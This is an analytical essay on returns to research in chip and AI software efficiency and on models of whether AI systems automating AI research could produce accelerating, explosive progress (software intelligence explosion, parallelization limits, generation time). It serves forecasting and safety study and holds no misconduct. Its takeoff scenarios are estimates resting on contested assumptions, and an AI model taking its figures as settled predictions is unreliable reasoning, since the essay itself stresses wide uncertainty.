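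Wars are the closest thing to an experiment here, because governments order weapons for reasons unrelated to their cost. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020) cites evidence that experience and an exogenous time trend contributed about equally to the falling cost of military products in the Second World War. If research likewise accounted for only half of the progress in chips, r would be about 2.5 instead of 5. This is a guess by analogy, and making bombers has little in common with making processors. The same paper mentions a finding that technologies keep improving exponentially even when the number of patents doesn't grow exponentially. This counts somewhat against the research model, although patents are a crude measure of research.

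The AI boom has so far been a poor test of how investment affects hardware progress. Epoch AI's data show quarterly spending on AI chips rising from $3.8 billion in the first quarter of 2023 to $27 billion in the second quarter of 2024, while performance per dollar improved at only 6% a year. Most of the later gain came with Blackwell, whose GB300 chip offered 2.3 times the performance per dollar of the H100 at the end of 2025. Because that gain came with a new design, it looks more like a result of research than of manufacturing experience. But Epoch AI records prices, not production costs, and a company with more orders than it can fill has no reason to pass savings on. Nvidia also started designing Blackwell before most of the boom's revenue arrived, so the boom can't have funded much of that research.

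### Faster research and the limits of silicon

An r of 5 implies that hardware would improve much faster if research effort started growing faster. With λ = 1 and β = 0.2, density doubles every 2 years on the balanced growth path when research doubles every 10, roughly as in the historical record. If research instead doubled every 3 years, density on the new balanced growth path would double every 3/5 of a year, or about 7 months.

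The industry would need a long time to reach that pace. With these values, the doubling time of density t years after the change is

0.6 + 1.4 × 2^(−t/3) years.

| Years after the change | Research effort | Doubling time of density | Total gain in density | Gain on the old trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1× | 24 months | 1× | 1× |
| 3 | 2× | 16 months | 3.7× | 2.8× |
| 5 | 3.2× | 12.5 months | 12× | 5.7× |
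| 10 | 10× | 9 months | about 700× | 32× |
| 20 | 100× | 7.4 months | about 30 million× | about 1,000× |

Growth gets halfway to its new rate after a little over six years. This takes longer than in the software examples because research effort grows more slowly, doubling every 3 years instead of every 6 or 24 months. Davidson found a similar delay in his projection. He guessed that research could grow about 17% a year once companies and governments recognize what AI is worth. Computations per dollar would end up doubling every 9 months, but reaching that rate would take more than ten years.

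The first few rows of the table are plausible. Research would have to triple in five years, which is fast for an established industry. American space research grew faster than that between 1954 and 1966, but it started from a small base. The last row is implausible because no known way of making chips could pack 30 million times as many transistors into the same area.

Transistors consist of atoms, so engineers can't keep halving their size. Every operation also uses energy to switch transistors and charge the wires between them, and that energy turns into heat. In *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) estimated how efficient processors could become with CMOS, the transistor technology behind nearly all of today's processors. They combined a bound based on the energy lost in the wires with a broader accounting of a processor's main uses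 of energy. Their central estimate, which they aimed to get right only to within a factor of ten, is 4.7 × 10^15 four-bit operations per joule, about 200 times the efficiency of processors at the time.

At one doubling every two years, the industry would reach the limit of a 200-fold gain, or 7.6 doublings, in about 15 years. Energy efficiency has improved at the same rate as density, so the worked example also applies to it. With research doubling every 3 years, the 200-fold gain would take about 8.6 years, and the doubling time at that point would still be more than 9 months. If the true limit were ten times higher, the industry would reach it after 11 years, with a doubling time of 8.5 months. In both cases, efficiency would reach the limit before its doubling time fell to 7 months, the equation's long-run value.

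Returns to hardware research should shrink as computations per dollar approach their physical maximum, so a fixed r becomes unrealistic well before that limit. The *Takeoff speeds report* lets r fall toward zero as the limit nears. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of the economic effects of automation, lets users set the ceiling on hardware efficiency. Davidson and colleagues lower one of their estimates of hardware returns from about 6 to about 4 because the easier improvements have already been made, then lower it again by an unstated amount because experts think the current technology is nearing its limits. They still expect r to stay well above 1.

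Funding for hardware research also reaches a limit, though later. Davidson assumes that it peaks at 3% of world output, about 35 times what the semiconductor industry was spending when he wrote. Spending that doubled every 3 years would reach that level in about 15 years.

None of this applies directly to a successor to CMOS, which would have a different limit and possibly a different r. Davidson notes that progress under a new technology could be faster or slower than it is now, and he expects that inventing one would draw on all of electronics and materials science. Semiconductor companies spent about $80 billion on research in 2022, whereas computing and electronics research together came to perhaps $400 billion a year. Doubling the larger sum would be a much bigger undertaking, and the record of Moore's law provides no estimate of how much progress that would produce.

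## The historical record for software

Chip makers publish prices and specifications, but analysts have to infer the efficiency of AI software from the performance of finished models. Their central estimates of its growth range from about 3× to 16× a year. This disagreement carries over into estimates of r, the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of research effort. Research effort is also hard to measure. Estimates of growth in the number of people working on AI range from 1.2× to 2.4× a year.

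### What compute growth leaves unexplained

A new model usually outperforms an older one because its developer used both more compute and better software. Analysts estimate how much of the improvement came from the extra compute and attribute the rest to software.

Suppose that ten times the compute adds 10 points to a model's score if the software stays the same. A year later, a company releases a model that used twice the compute and scores 8 points higher. The extra compute accounts for about 3 of those points. With the old software, the other 5 points would have required a further increase in compute of about 3.2 times (10^0.5), so software efficiency grew by that factor.

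Any error in the compute estimate changes that remainder. If the new model had really used four times the compute, only 2 points would be left for software, and the efficiency gain would shrink to 1.6-fold. The remainder also includes gains from better training data, which is intentional. But it includes gains from tuning a model to do well on popular tests too, even if the model is no better at anything else.

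In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho, who led the 2024 study of language models, explains how analysts apply this idea to real models. Some pick a score and track the least compute any model needs to reach it. Few models score close to any given level, so a single pair can dominate the result. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used about a fifth of the training compute. Taken literally, that is a fivefold efficiency gain in a month, which would compound to roughly 240-million-fold in a year.

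Others fit one formula to all the models at once, as Ho and his co-authors did in 2024. This makes better use of scarce data but requires more assumptions. Their formula treats all companies as having the same software at any given date, although some clearly have better algorithms and data. Parker Whitfill has argued that this could bias the estimate in either direction, and that true growth might be as much as nine times slower than estimated. Ho accepts that the objection could be devastating.

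He still thinks that efficiency improves several-fold a year, partly because simple comparisons support this. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but scores far higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Judging by how scores rose with compute among OpenAI's earlier models, the gap in scores implies an efficiency gain of 2 to 5× a year.

### Threefold, sixfold or tenfold

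Several groups have published estimates since Ho's 2024 study. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) used a statistical model, and Aaron Scher (2025) tracked the compute needed to reach fixed scores. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, published by Ho and other co-authors in December 2025, put many tests on one scale to compare models from different years.

Ho's latest figure is a personal best guess that includes post-training, the further training that teaches a model to follow instructions or reason through problems. *The Price of Progress*, by Gundlach and colleagues, measured the compute needed to run a model rather than to train it.

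| Estimate | Method | Efficiency growth per year | Published range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024), for 2012–2023 | Statistical model | 3× | 1.5–64× (95%) |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) | Statistical model | 3.6× | 2–37× (95%) |
| Scher (2025) | Compute at fixed scores | 16× | 2–200× (80%), around a best guess of 20× |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025) | Statistical model on a combined scale | 6× | 2–50× across model families |
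| Ho, for Epoch AI (2026) | Judgement, including post-training | 10× | 2–50× (80%) |
| Gundlach and colleagues (2025), for inference | Price at a fixed score, less hardware gains | 3.2× | 1.5–6.8× (90%) |

The range for the 2024 study is much wider than the one first published because Ho recalculated it with newer data. The estimates also depend heavily on the method. *Rosetta Stone* reports 6× from its main approach, but 10× and 20× from two others. The later estimates are mostly higher, perhaps because progress has sped up or just because they include some post-training. Ho thinks a speed-up is possible. The threefold rate is best read as a past rate, since its data end in 2023.

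A tenfold efficiency gain each year looks odd over longer periods. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so at that rate efficiency would have risen about a million-fold between them. Ho doubts that changes in model design could explain so much. Cunningham and colleagues put the saving for matching GPT-2 at 700-fold over seven years, or only about 2.5× a year.

Better data may explain part of the gap. Developers have moved from raw web text to filtered and synthetic data aimed at the tasks they care about. They also use distillation, in which a small model learns from the output of a larger "teacher" model. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with about 3% of the training compute. But analysts usually count only the small model's compute, so some of the apparent efficiency gain comes from compute used on the teacher. Some studies tried to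 exclude distilled models and still found very fast progress, so distillation probably isn't the whole explanation.

The inference figure is more useful if AI systems are going to do research, because inference efficiency determines how many of them a fixed stock of chips can run. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) describes how Gundlach and colleagues estimated it. They tracked the price of reaching a fixed score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, using models that anyone can download and run. They then removed the gains from cheaper hardware, about 1.3× a year.

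Raw prices fell much faster, by a factor of 9 to 900 a year depending on the test and the score. One reason is that a company can make a model cheaper to run by training a smaller one for longer. Using 10 to 100 times as much training compute cuts inference compute roughly tenfold. That saving comes from compute rather than research, so counting it as progress would inflate the estimate of r.

### From efficiency to returns

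In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) estimated that OpenAI's staff had grown about 2.3-fold a year since ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Davidson and co-authors (2026) found growth of about 2.4-fold a year across AI laboratories. Tadepalli averages the two, which gives 1.24 doublings of staff a year. If efficiency triples each year, it doubles 1.58 times, and r is 1.58/1.24, or 1.3. If efficiency grows tenfold each year, it doubles 3.32 times, and r is 2.7.

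Replacing 3× with 10× would raise published estimates of r by less than the several-fold increase Ho suggests, because a tenfold gain contains only 2.1 times as many doublings as a threefold gain.

Both ratios also count progress that came from OpenAI's growing computing budget as the work of its staff. According to Ho and Whitfill, the company's spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold a year. To weight compute against staff, they estimated compute's share of the research budget. OpenAI's 2024 figures, $700 million for salaries and $1 billion for research compute, put that share at 59%. When they added stock awards and a wider range of research costs, and counted only research staff, they got about 75%. They settled on two-thirds. With that weighting, research effort grew about 3.2-fold a year, close to the threefold growth that Cunningham and colleagues assumed.

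| Efficiency growth per year | r, counting staff only | r, counting staff and compute | r for labour alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 1.3 | 0.96 | 0.32 |
| 3.6× | 1.5 | 1.1 | 0.37 |
| 6× | 2.1 | 1.6 | 0.52 |
| 10× | 2.7 | 2.0 | 0.67 |

The last column is r for all inputs multiplied by labour's one-third share of the cost. Efficiency would have to grow about 30-fold a year for the result to reach 1, and even that assumes labour's share would stay at one-third as the company added researchers.

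Even the values in the middle column may be too high, because the 3.7-fold growth in compute is measured in dollars. If OpenAI also got 49% more computation per dollar each year, in line with Epoch AI's figure for chips since 2023, its compute grew 5.5-fold a year. With efficiency tripling, r for all inputs would then fall from 0.96 to about 0.8.

However, differences in timing could make these ratios too low. The threefold estimate covers 2012 to 2023, whereas the staff figures start in late 2022. If laboratories hired more slowly before ChatGPT, r was higher than these ratios. If hiring sped up recently, that would also lower the ratio temporarily, because software progress takes time to respond to faster growth in effort.

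Tadepalli's own estimate is lower than most. He gives half the weight to Gundlach and colleagues' inference figure and a sixth each to the 2024 language-model study, the computer-vision study and an estimate excluding gains that depend on the scale of compute. This weighting gives efficiency growth of about 2.5× a year and an r of 1.07, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52. The result depends heavily on the last source, which found growth of only about 9% a year; without it, r would be about 1.3.

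His denominator counts only staff and leaves out experimental compute, because he wants to know how far AI labour can replace human labour. In his model of whether software research can accelerate with fixed compute and staff, learning the true growth of efficiency would remove 45% of the uncertainty, compared with 11% for the true growth of research inputs.

### Chess and other software

An average growth rate doesn't measure how progress responds to changes in effort. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho found better data for this in Stockfish, an open-source chess engine. Its developers propose small changes and test them in games on Fishtest, an online system that records every test. They also estimate how much each update raises the engine's Elo rating, a measure of playing strength.

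Extra computing time also makes Stockfish stronger by a known amount, so the researchers measured algorithmic efficiency by converting each Elo gain into the additional computing time that would have had the same effect. They measured research effort by the number of tests. Epoch AI reports an r of 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15, so doubling research effort eventually makes the engine about 1.8 times as efficient. The 95% interval is roughly 0.53 to 1.12, which suggests an r below 1 but doesn't rule out a higher one.

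Tests are an imperfect measure of effort because each one uses computer time as well as a developer's idea, so the 0.83 is closer to a return on ideas and experiments together than on labour alone. Testing a chess engine also takes much less computer time than testing a large language model.

The same team looked at four other kinds of software, including programs that solve logic puzzles (SAT solvers) and linear programming, which finds the best plan under a set of constraints. For each field, they had only one average rate of progress and counts of publishing authors. They started from a wide range of plausible values for λ and β and gave more weight to the combinations that fitted the average rate.

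Ho and Whitfill used the same technique for three fields of AI. They say they counted papers, while Chan and colleagues describe the measure as a count of unique authors. The table gives the estimates from both studies. The individual values for logic solvers and linear programming, and the first estimate for vision, come from Davidson and colleagues.

| Field | What became more efficient | r | Interval |
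|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | Running the program | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 (95%) |
| Linear programming | Running the program | 1.1 | Includes 1 |
| Logic solvers | Running the program | 3.5 | Includes 1 |
| Computer vision, Erdil and colleagues | Training | 1.4 | Includes 1 |
| Computer vision, Ho and Whitfill | Training | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 (90%) |
| Reinforcement learning, Ho and Whitfill | Use of training data | Between 1.2 and 1.9 | 0.38–2.71 (90%) |
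| Language models, Ho and Whitfill | Training | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 (90%) |

Most of the central values are above 1, but only the interval for language models excludes 1. The intervals also depend on the researchers' starting ranges, since one growth rate can't narrow them very far. A single growth rate also can't test the growth equation, because many combinations of λ and β fit it perfectly. Epoch AI gives the chess result more weight for this reason, even though chess is further from modern AI. That seems reasonable, since six estimates above 1 from crude data don't clearly outweigh one below 1 from good data, especially when all six use the same method and the same kind of proxy for effort.

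### Whose work counts as research

Publication counts are a poor measure of work on improving language models, because much of that work consists of training models inside companies, which the counts don't capture directly. If that work grew faster than the number of papers, the estimates understate the growth in effort, and r should be lower than estimated.

Ideas also move between fields. Most language models use residual connections, shortcuts that carry information past some of a network's layers, and these owe a lot to computer vision research. Ho and Whitfill could have counted every vision paper, but many have nothing to do with language. Chan and colleagues point out that leaving out a neighbouring field distorts r only if research there grew at a different rate than language research.

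Staff counts at the leading companies have a similar problem. OpenAI's researchers draw on academic work, and both the number of academic researchers and the supply of academic computing have probably grown more slowly than at AI companies. Including academia would therefore lower the measured growth of research effort and raise the estimate of r. Ho and Whitfill note that outside ideas may be less useful to companies because nobody has tested them at the largest scales, and this would make the correction smaller.

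The correction could still be large. Tadepalli puts the growth of research and engineering staff across the whole sector at about 23% a year. If efficiency tripled each year, that would make r about 5.3, compared with 1.3 for the leading laboratories' staff. Neither is a good estimate, because the larger would require an average engineer anywhere in the sector to matter as much to frontier AI as a researcher at OpenAI, and the smaller would require outsiders to contribute nothing.

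Data is another missing input. Ho reports that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, and Surge AI, which sells training data, had annual revenue above $1 billion by mid-2025. Data bought from outside suppliers improves OpenAI's models without adding to its headcount. If these purchases have grown faster than staff and computers, r for all inputs is lower than the estimates.

### The case for returns above 1

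Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson made the case for high returns in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025). They argued that progress could plausibly keep accelerating if AI did all AI research on a fixed stock of hardware. For several fields, they compared how quickly software had doubled with the growth of research inputs. Tadepalli summarises their evidence as putting r between 1 and 4.

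They also argued that the usual threefold estimate of progress is too low, and their case is supported by the fact that the estimate omits post-training. Research that Davidson co-wrote in 2023 found that individual post-training techniques often improved performance as much as using 5 to 30 times more training compute would. Early reasoning models gave a roughly tenfold gain on some science and mathematics tests. Anthropic has estimated post-training progress at about 3× a year, but gave no reasoning for the figure. Combined with a threefold annual gain in initial training, that would make 9× a year, close to Ho's best guess. There is too little public data on post-training compute to check this properly.

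Davidson and colleagues add that efficiency gains also make AI more capable. A company that needs half as much compute to train last year's model can use the compute it saves to train a smarter one, which might contribute more to research than two copies of the old model. They think this raises r significantly. But r is progress per unit of effort, so progress would also have to be measured in intelligence, and Ho and Whitfill point out that intelligence has plausibly grown much more slowly than effective compute, which would lower r. Nobody has good data on how much more research a smarter AI system does, so the size of the overall correction is unknown.

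The adjustment for fixed compute lowers r. In a forum post, Davidson gives two reasons to expect slower progress without new hardware. Researchers would have less compute for experiments than if the past trend had continued. They would also lose access to new scales of hardware, where some algorithms work for the first time and nobody has yet made the easiest improvements.

He lowered his median only moderately, to about 3, to account for the loss of experiments. He reasoned that the most important experiments are nearly as large as the biggest training runs. Because training runs grew along with the supply of compute, companies haven't been able to run more of these experiments over time, so past progress can't have depended on a rising number of them. He then lowered the estimate again to account for the fixed scale of hardware, and he and Thomas Houlden later estimated 1.2, with a range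 of 0.4 to 3.6.

According to Davidson and colleagues, Eth and Davidson settled on a range of 0.5 to 2, with a geometric midpoint of 1, after adjusting for limited experimental compute. One reason not to lower the estimate further, according to Forethought, is that better algorithms have historically reduced the compute needed for experiments and training runs, so researchers might keep running them faster on the same chips. That helps less if the experiments that matter must grow as large as the best models.

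Ho and Whitfill are more pessimistic. They divide all their estimates of r by three, in line with compute's two-thirds share of the budget. This puts every estimate below 1, including the highest, for language models, which falls from 1.89 to 0.63. Eth and Davidson only roughly halve theirs, and they start from faster software progress. The two groups are closer than their conclusions suggest, because an r of 0.6 falls within both sets of estimates. But once AI does the research, an r slightly above 1 has very different implications from one slightly below.

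When staff and compute grow together, the evidence on balance supports an r above 1 if efficiency improves 6 to 10× a year, and an r near 1 if it improves about 3×. When research labour grows but compute is held fixed, an r below 1 looks somewhat more likely. The cost-share calculation gives 0.3 to 0.7, and r could be well above 1 only if there is a large bonus for capability or if progress depends much less on compute than the budget implies. Davidson and colleagues are more optimistic and put the chance that software improvements alone could sustain accelerating progress at about 50%.

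A more basic objection is that compute and software advanced together throughout the period. Epoch AI suggests that better hardware may have let researchers explore more complex algorithms, some of which then improved efficiency. If so, we can't tell from the data how much software would have progressed without the better hardware. Multiplying r by labour's share corrects for compute as an input to research, but not for improvements that only work on bigger computers.

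### Only the ratio is visible

Researchers can estimate only the ratio λ/β from steady growth, so most of these studies give little information about λ or β separately. Chan and colleagues average the central values across Ho and Whitfill's three AI fields and get a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01.

Taken literally, a λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, so the benefit of researchers helping one another would far outweigh any duplicated work. Ho and Whitfill call such values unrealistic and attribute them to a lack of data.

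Stockfish is the exception, because its records cover many rises and falls in both effort and progress. AI companies may have similar records, with the date of each improvement, the compute it saved, and the staff and experiments behind it, but they haven't published them.

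## Theory of what happens when AI does the research

Historically, research effort grew because companies hired people and bought computers, and better software did little to increase it. If AI systems do the research, better software also means more researchers, who then improve the software further. The value of r determines whether this loop speeds up or slows down.

### Closing the loop

Suppose that AI systems take over all the research at a company with a fixed stock of chips. When algorithmic efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. Leaving experimental compute aside, research effort is then proportional to A, or R = kA for some constant k. The growth equation becomes

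dA/dt = k^λ · A^(1+λ−β),

and dividing by A gives the growth rate

g_A = k^λ · A^(λ−β).

Each doubling of A doubles the workforce, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, but it also makes ideas harder to find, which divides the growth rate by 2^β. Growth therefore speeds up only if λ is larger than β, meaning r is above 1. If r is exactly 1, A grows at a constant rate. If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the one before, even though AI does all the research.

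Full automation alone isn't enough to accelerate progress. If a company doubles its research effort every 12 months through hiring and spending, and r is 0.8, its software doubles every 15 months. Under full automation with fixed compute, effort grows only as fast as software, so it now doubles every 15 months instead of 12, and progress slows. If r is 1.2, software doubles every 10 months, so automation makes effort grow faster than hiring and spending did, and progress accelerates.

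Davidson and colleagues give human population growth as an example of a loop that accelerated. More people had more ideas for producing food, and the extra food supported more people. Starting from about 200 million people in the year 0, the first doubling took 1,100 years, and the next four took 660, 140, 60 and 40 years. They expect r to fall below 1 eventually in any technology, which would make acceleration only one part of an S-shaped curve.

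Automation could also cause a large one-off jump in research effort, whatever the value of r. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's inference compute can produce about 10^13 tokens (fragments of words) a day. AI systems write about 500,000 tokens on a research task of up to eight hours, so the company could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, while frontier companies now employ thousands. The estimate assumes that expert-level systems would cost no more to run than today's, and that OpenAI would stop using any of this compute to serve customers.

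Even a much smaller jump would matter. Suppose λ is 0.4 and β is 0.5, so that r is 0.8, and automation raises effort 100-fold overnight. Progress immediately becomes 100^0.4, or 6.3, times as fast. Over the next year efficiency rises 20-fold, compared with 1.7-fold at the old pace, and by the end of the year progress is still 4.7 times as fast as before the jump. An r below 1 rules out self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress keeps speeding up with no growth in human staff or physical compute, but it still allows several very fast years.

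### A tenfold pace in 17 months

Chan and colleagues also calculated how fast the loop would accelerate if r stayed at the level of past estimates. They used the averages of Ho and Whitfill's central values, λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. Each doubling of A then multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or 1.31, so each doubling takes 76% as long as the last. They assumed the first doubling would take 4.5 months, which roughly matches the sixfold yearly growth that *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* found.

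For progress to become ten times as fast, A has to double log₂(10)/0.39, or about 8.5, times. They rounded this up to nine and added the lengths of the doublings:

4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) ÷ (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months.

A year's worth of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

Ho and Whitfill themselves consider a λ this high unrealistic, and automation would magnify the problem. If automation increased a company's researchers from 2,000 to 2 million, the low end of Chan and colleagues' range, a λ of 1.40 would make progress about 16,000 times as fast on the first day. Ord writes the equation with λ no higher than 1.

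A lower λ fits the historical record equally well if β falls with it. If λ is capped at 1 and r stays at 1.39, β is 0.72 and progress takes about 23 months to become ten times as fast. The table repeats the calculation for other values, keeping the first doubling at 4.5 months.

| λ | β | r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time to a tenfold pace | Rise in A by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
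| 1.40 | 1.01 | 1.39 | 76% | 17 months | 370× |
| 1.00 | 0.72 | 1.39 | 82% | 23 months | 3,900× |
| 0.60 | 0.43 | 1.39 | 89% | 37 months | about 1 million× |
| 0.60 | 0.50 | 1.20 | 93% | 60 months | 10 billion× |
| 0.47 | 1.01 | 0.46 | 146% | Never | |

The first three rows have the same r, so r alone doesn't determine the speed of an explosion. A lower λ also requires more room for improvement. In the second row, r has to stay above 1 while efficiency rises 3,900-fold, more than five times the total gain since GPT-2. Nobody knows how much further efficiency can rise, but an acceleration that requires a 10-billion-fold gain will probably hit a limit first.

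All the times are proportional to the length of the first doubling. If efficiency only triples each year, the first doubling takes 7.6 months instead of 4.5, and the 23 months become 39. But 4.5 months is the current pace with human researchers, so the calculation leaves out any initial jump in effort. A large jump would make the first doubling much shorter.

The last row shows the result if λ falls to a third of 1.40, in line with labour's one-third share of the research budget. Chan and colleagues ignored limits on compute for simplicity. But if compute is fixed, the relevant r is the one for labour alone, which is roughly 0.3 to 0.7 on the historical data.

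A software loop that is too weak to accelerate on its own could still accelerate if AI also improved chips. The size of the AI workforce depends on software efficiency multiplied by available computing power, so the growth rates of the two add up. Davidson and colleagues note that their r values can be added too, and 0.5 for software plus 3 for chip technology is well above 1. They estimate about a 65% chance that chip technology could sustain acceleration by itself, and about a 75% chance that it could in combination with software. A loop that includes chips would run more slowly than one with software alone, because new chips take a long time to make.

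### More researchers or better ones

The assumption that R is proportional to A holds most clearly for inference efficiency, which determines how many copies the chips can run. Better training efficiency gives the company a more capable model instead of more copies, so someone has to judge how many of the old researchers each new one is worth. Chan and colleagues assume that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to training efficiency, but they call this potentially questionable. This assumption matters because the estimates of r for AI come from training efficiency.

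A more general version lets the workforce grow in proportion to A^m. Acceleration then requires m × r > 1, so m must exceed 0.72 if r is 1.39, or 2 if r is the labour-only value of 0.5.

Estimates of m are rough. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate by Davidson that each doubling of training compute doubles the output from each unit of inference compute one to two times, which puts m between 1 and 2. If the developer uses the spare training compute only to reduce the compute needed to run a model, m is between 0.5 and 1, because training with 10 to 100 times as much compute cuts the compute needed to run the model tenfold. This lower range leaves out gains in capability, which the first range includes. Chan and colleagues suggest that m could be higher still, because even a huge number of mediocre researchers may be unable to replace a brilliant one.

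Davidson and colleagues avoid choosing a value by counting any improvement as a doubling of software if it helps research as much as doubling inference efficiency would. This keeps R proportional to A by definition, but it moves the uncertainty into r, since nobody has measured past progress this way.

### When people still do some of the work

AI may automate most research tasks long before it automates all of them. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, models this case. He is a different economist from the Charles Jones whose growth equation the AI literature uses. In his model, research consists of many tasks, and total effort is a kind of average of the work done on each:

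R = (average of x^θ)^(1/θ), with θ = (σ − 1)/σ.

Here x is the amount of work done on a task, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. When σ is below 1, extra work on one task makes up poorly for too little work on another. When σ is close to 0, the task with the least work sets the total.

Now let AI take over a share α of the tasks that people do, and let AI labour become unlimited. Research effort rises at most by a factor of

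(1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ)).

With 80% of tasks automated, the limit is 5-fold when σ is close to 0 and 25-fold when σ is 0.5. The 5-fold gain comes from the human researchers all moving to the remaining fifth of the tasks, where they do five times as much work on each. When σ is 0.5, the average is a harmonic mean, and the unlimited work on the automated tasks contributes another factor of 5.

| Share of human tasks automated | σ near 0 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.67 |
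|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2× | 4× | 8× |
| 80% | 5× | 25× | 125× |
| 90% | 10× | 100× | 1,000× |
| 99% | 100× | 10,000× | 1 million× |

These limits apply to research effort, and progress may rise less. With λ = 0.6, the 5-fold and 25-fold increases in effort would make progress 2.6 and 6.9 times as fast at first. The limits also assume that displaced researchers are equally good at the remaining tasks, which seems optimistic if those tasks are hard to automate because they require rare skills.

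Benjamin Jones concludes that the range of tasks AI can do matters more than how well it does them. In one of his examples, σ is 0.5, machines already account for a third of research spending, and they do half of all research tasks. AI must then take over about half of the human tasks before the pace can rise tenfold, however capable it is. Machines would have to be about 100 times as productive as today's at 60% automation, and about 10 times as productive at 80%.

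The best evidence on σ comes from Jones's earlier work with Mohammad Ahmadpoor on hundreds of scientific and technical fields, where the median was about 0.5. That study compared teams of people, so it may be weak evidence about what happens when machines take over some of their tasks. Jones points out that computers now do regression calculations in a minute that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economics hasn't advanced at anything like that rate. New tools can also create new tasks for humans, which would keep α from rising as fast as AI improves. But Jones accepts that AI could speed up software design or pure mathematics enormously, because nearly all the tasks in those fields are cognitive. AI research consists partly of such cognitive work and partly of experiments.

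With a fixed share of tasks automated and a fixed human staff, the software loop can't accelerate forever. As A rises, effort levels off at its limit, and progress slows as it does when a company freezes hiring. To keep effort growing in proportion to A, AI must keep taking over tasks. If σ is 0.5, the share of tasks left to people has to halve at least once for every two doublings of A. If σ is close to 0, it has to halve with every doubling. Chan and colleagues think automation could advance fast enough, but say nobody has data on which tasks will be automated last.

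### Limits to parallel work

Even after full automation, a company may be unable to use all its AI researchers at once. The growth equation assumes that doubling their number raises the pace by the same proportion however many there already are. Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that this can't be right. He imagines a robot factory that assigns more and more of today's engineers to improving its productivity. No number of engineers could double productivity in ten minutes, because people have to find, install and test improvements, usually over several rounds.

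AI research has similar constraints. Many steps in an experiment or a training run have to wait for earlier ones, so more chips let a company run more experiments at once but don't make any single one finish sooner. A million AI researchers also each need something useful to do, and they have to learn from one another's results.

Trammell therefore adds a ceiling on how much research effort a field can use at once. The ceiling rises with "parallelization technology", meaning tools for dividing and combining work, such as Anthropic's software for coordinating teams of agents. If the ceiling rises at least as fast as research effort, the usual result holds. If it rises more slowly than effort but faster than the technological frontier, growth still explodes, but later. If it rises just fast enough to support exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making growth accelerate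 indefinitely.

In a simple version of the model, usable effort grows in proportion to A^p instead of A, with λ = 1 and β = 0.72. Growth accelerates if p is above 0.72. With p = 0.85, progress takes 47 months to reach a tenfold pace, instead of 23. With p = 0.7, progress slows from the start, even though r is still 1.39.

Trammell gives reasons why this ceiling might limit AI researchers less than people. New copies start with the same knowledge as the old ones and can share code and experiment records without years of training. They won't leave to found competitors. Developers might eventually make them more varied than a human team, although today's copies think much too alike. They can also become more intelligent, which speeds up research without adding to the headcount. He expects the switch from people to AI to cause a large, one-time rise in the ceiling. It is unknown whether the ceiling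 would then keep rising fast enough, because hardly anyone has studied this.

Chan and colleagues note that economists have tested these growth models mainly in economies that grow by a few percent a year. The historical record therefore offers little evidence about the effect of a millionfold increase in researchers. Trammell suggests giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed time and measuring when additional agents stop helping. The fixed time limit would help separate the effect of crowding from the effect of new ideas becoming harder to find.

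### The time between rounds of improvement

The growth equation also assumes that every improvement immediately helps to produce the next one. With Chan and colleagues' values, the doublings get so short that infinitely many fit into 19 months, and A becomes infinite at that point, which mathematicians call a singularity. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this to happen literally, but he argues that the equation goes wrong earlier than people assume because it leaves out what he calls the generation time, the time it takes to get from one AI system to the improved system that replaces it as a researcher.

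If the generation time can't fall below some minimum, only a finite number of rounds fit into any finite period. Each round adds a finite amount, so A stays finite, however quickly the gains grow. A singularity requires the rounds to shrink towards zero fast enough that infinitely many fit into a finite time. Ord takes an example from Solomonoff, in which AI researchers run on the chips they improve. The first doubling of chip speed takes two years, the next takes one year because the researchers now think twice as fast, the one after takes six months, and so on, so the total never exceeds four years. But if the rounds took 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 years and so on, their total length would grow without limit, and there would be no singularity however large the gain in each round.

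In Chan and colleagues' calculation, the ninth doubling takes about two weeks, but training runs for leading models can currently take three months or more. In the version with λ = 1 and an r of 1.39, progress takes 23 months to become ten times as fast if every improvement takes effect at once. If the company can replace its AI researchers only every three months, this takes about three and a half years, because the researchers keep making discoveries between replacements but don't become more numerous or capable. A minimum time between replacements therefore prevents a singularity but not an explosion, since growth still accelerates.

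Developers can improve an existing model without training a new one, either by training it further or by rewriting the software around it, which can take only hours. More efficient training could also shorten training runs. Ord replies that the quickest improvement loops affect only a small part of what makes an AI system good at research, so their gains would soon run out if nothing else changed.

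Ord considers it plausible that progress would start from today's exponential growth, speed up as automation shortens each round, and then settle into a much faster exponential once the rounds can't get any shorter. Later it would level off as AI approached a limit on its abilities or efficiency. The fast phase could still be dangerous. Ord points out that even a tenfold speed-up with no further acceleration would fit a decade of progress into each year.

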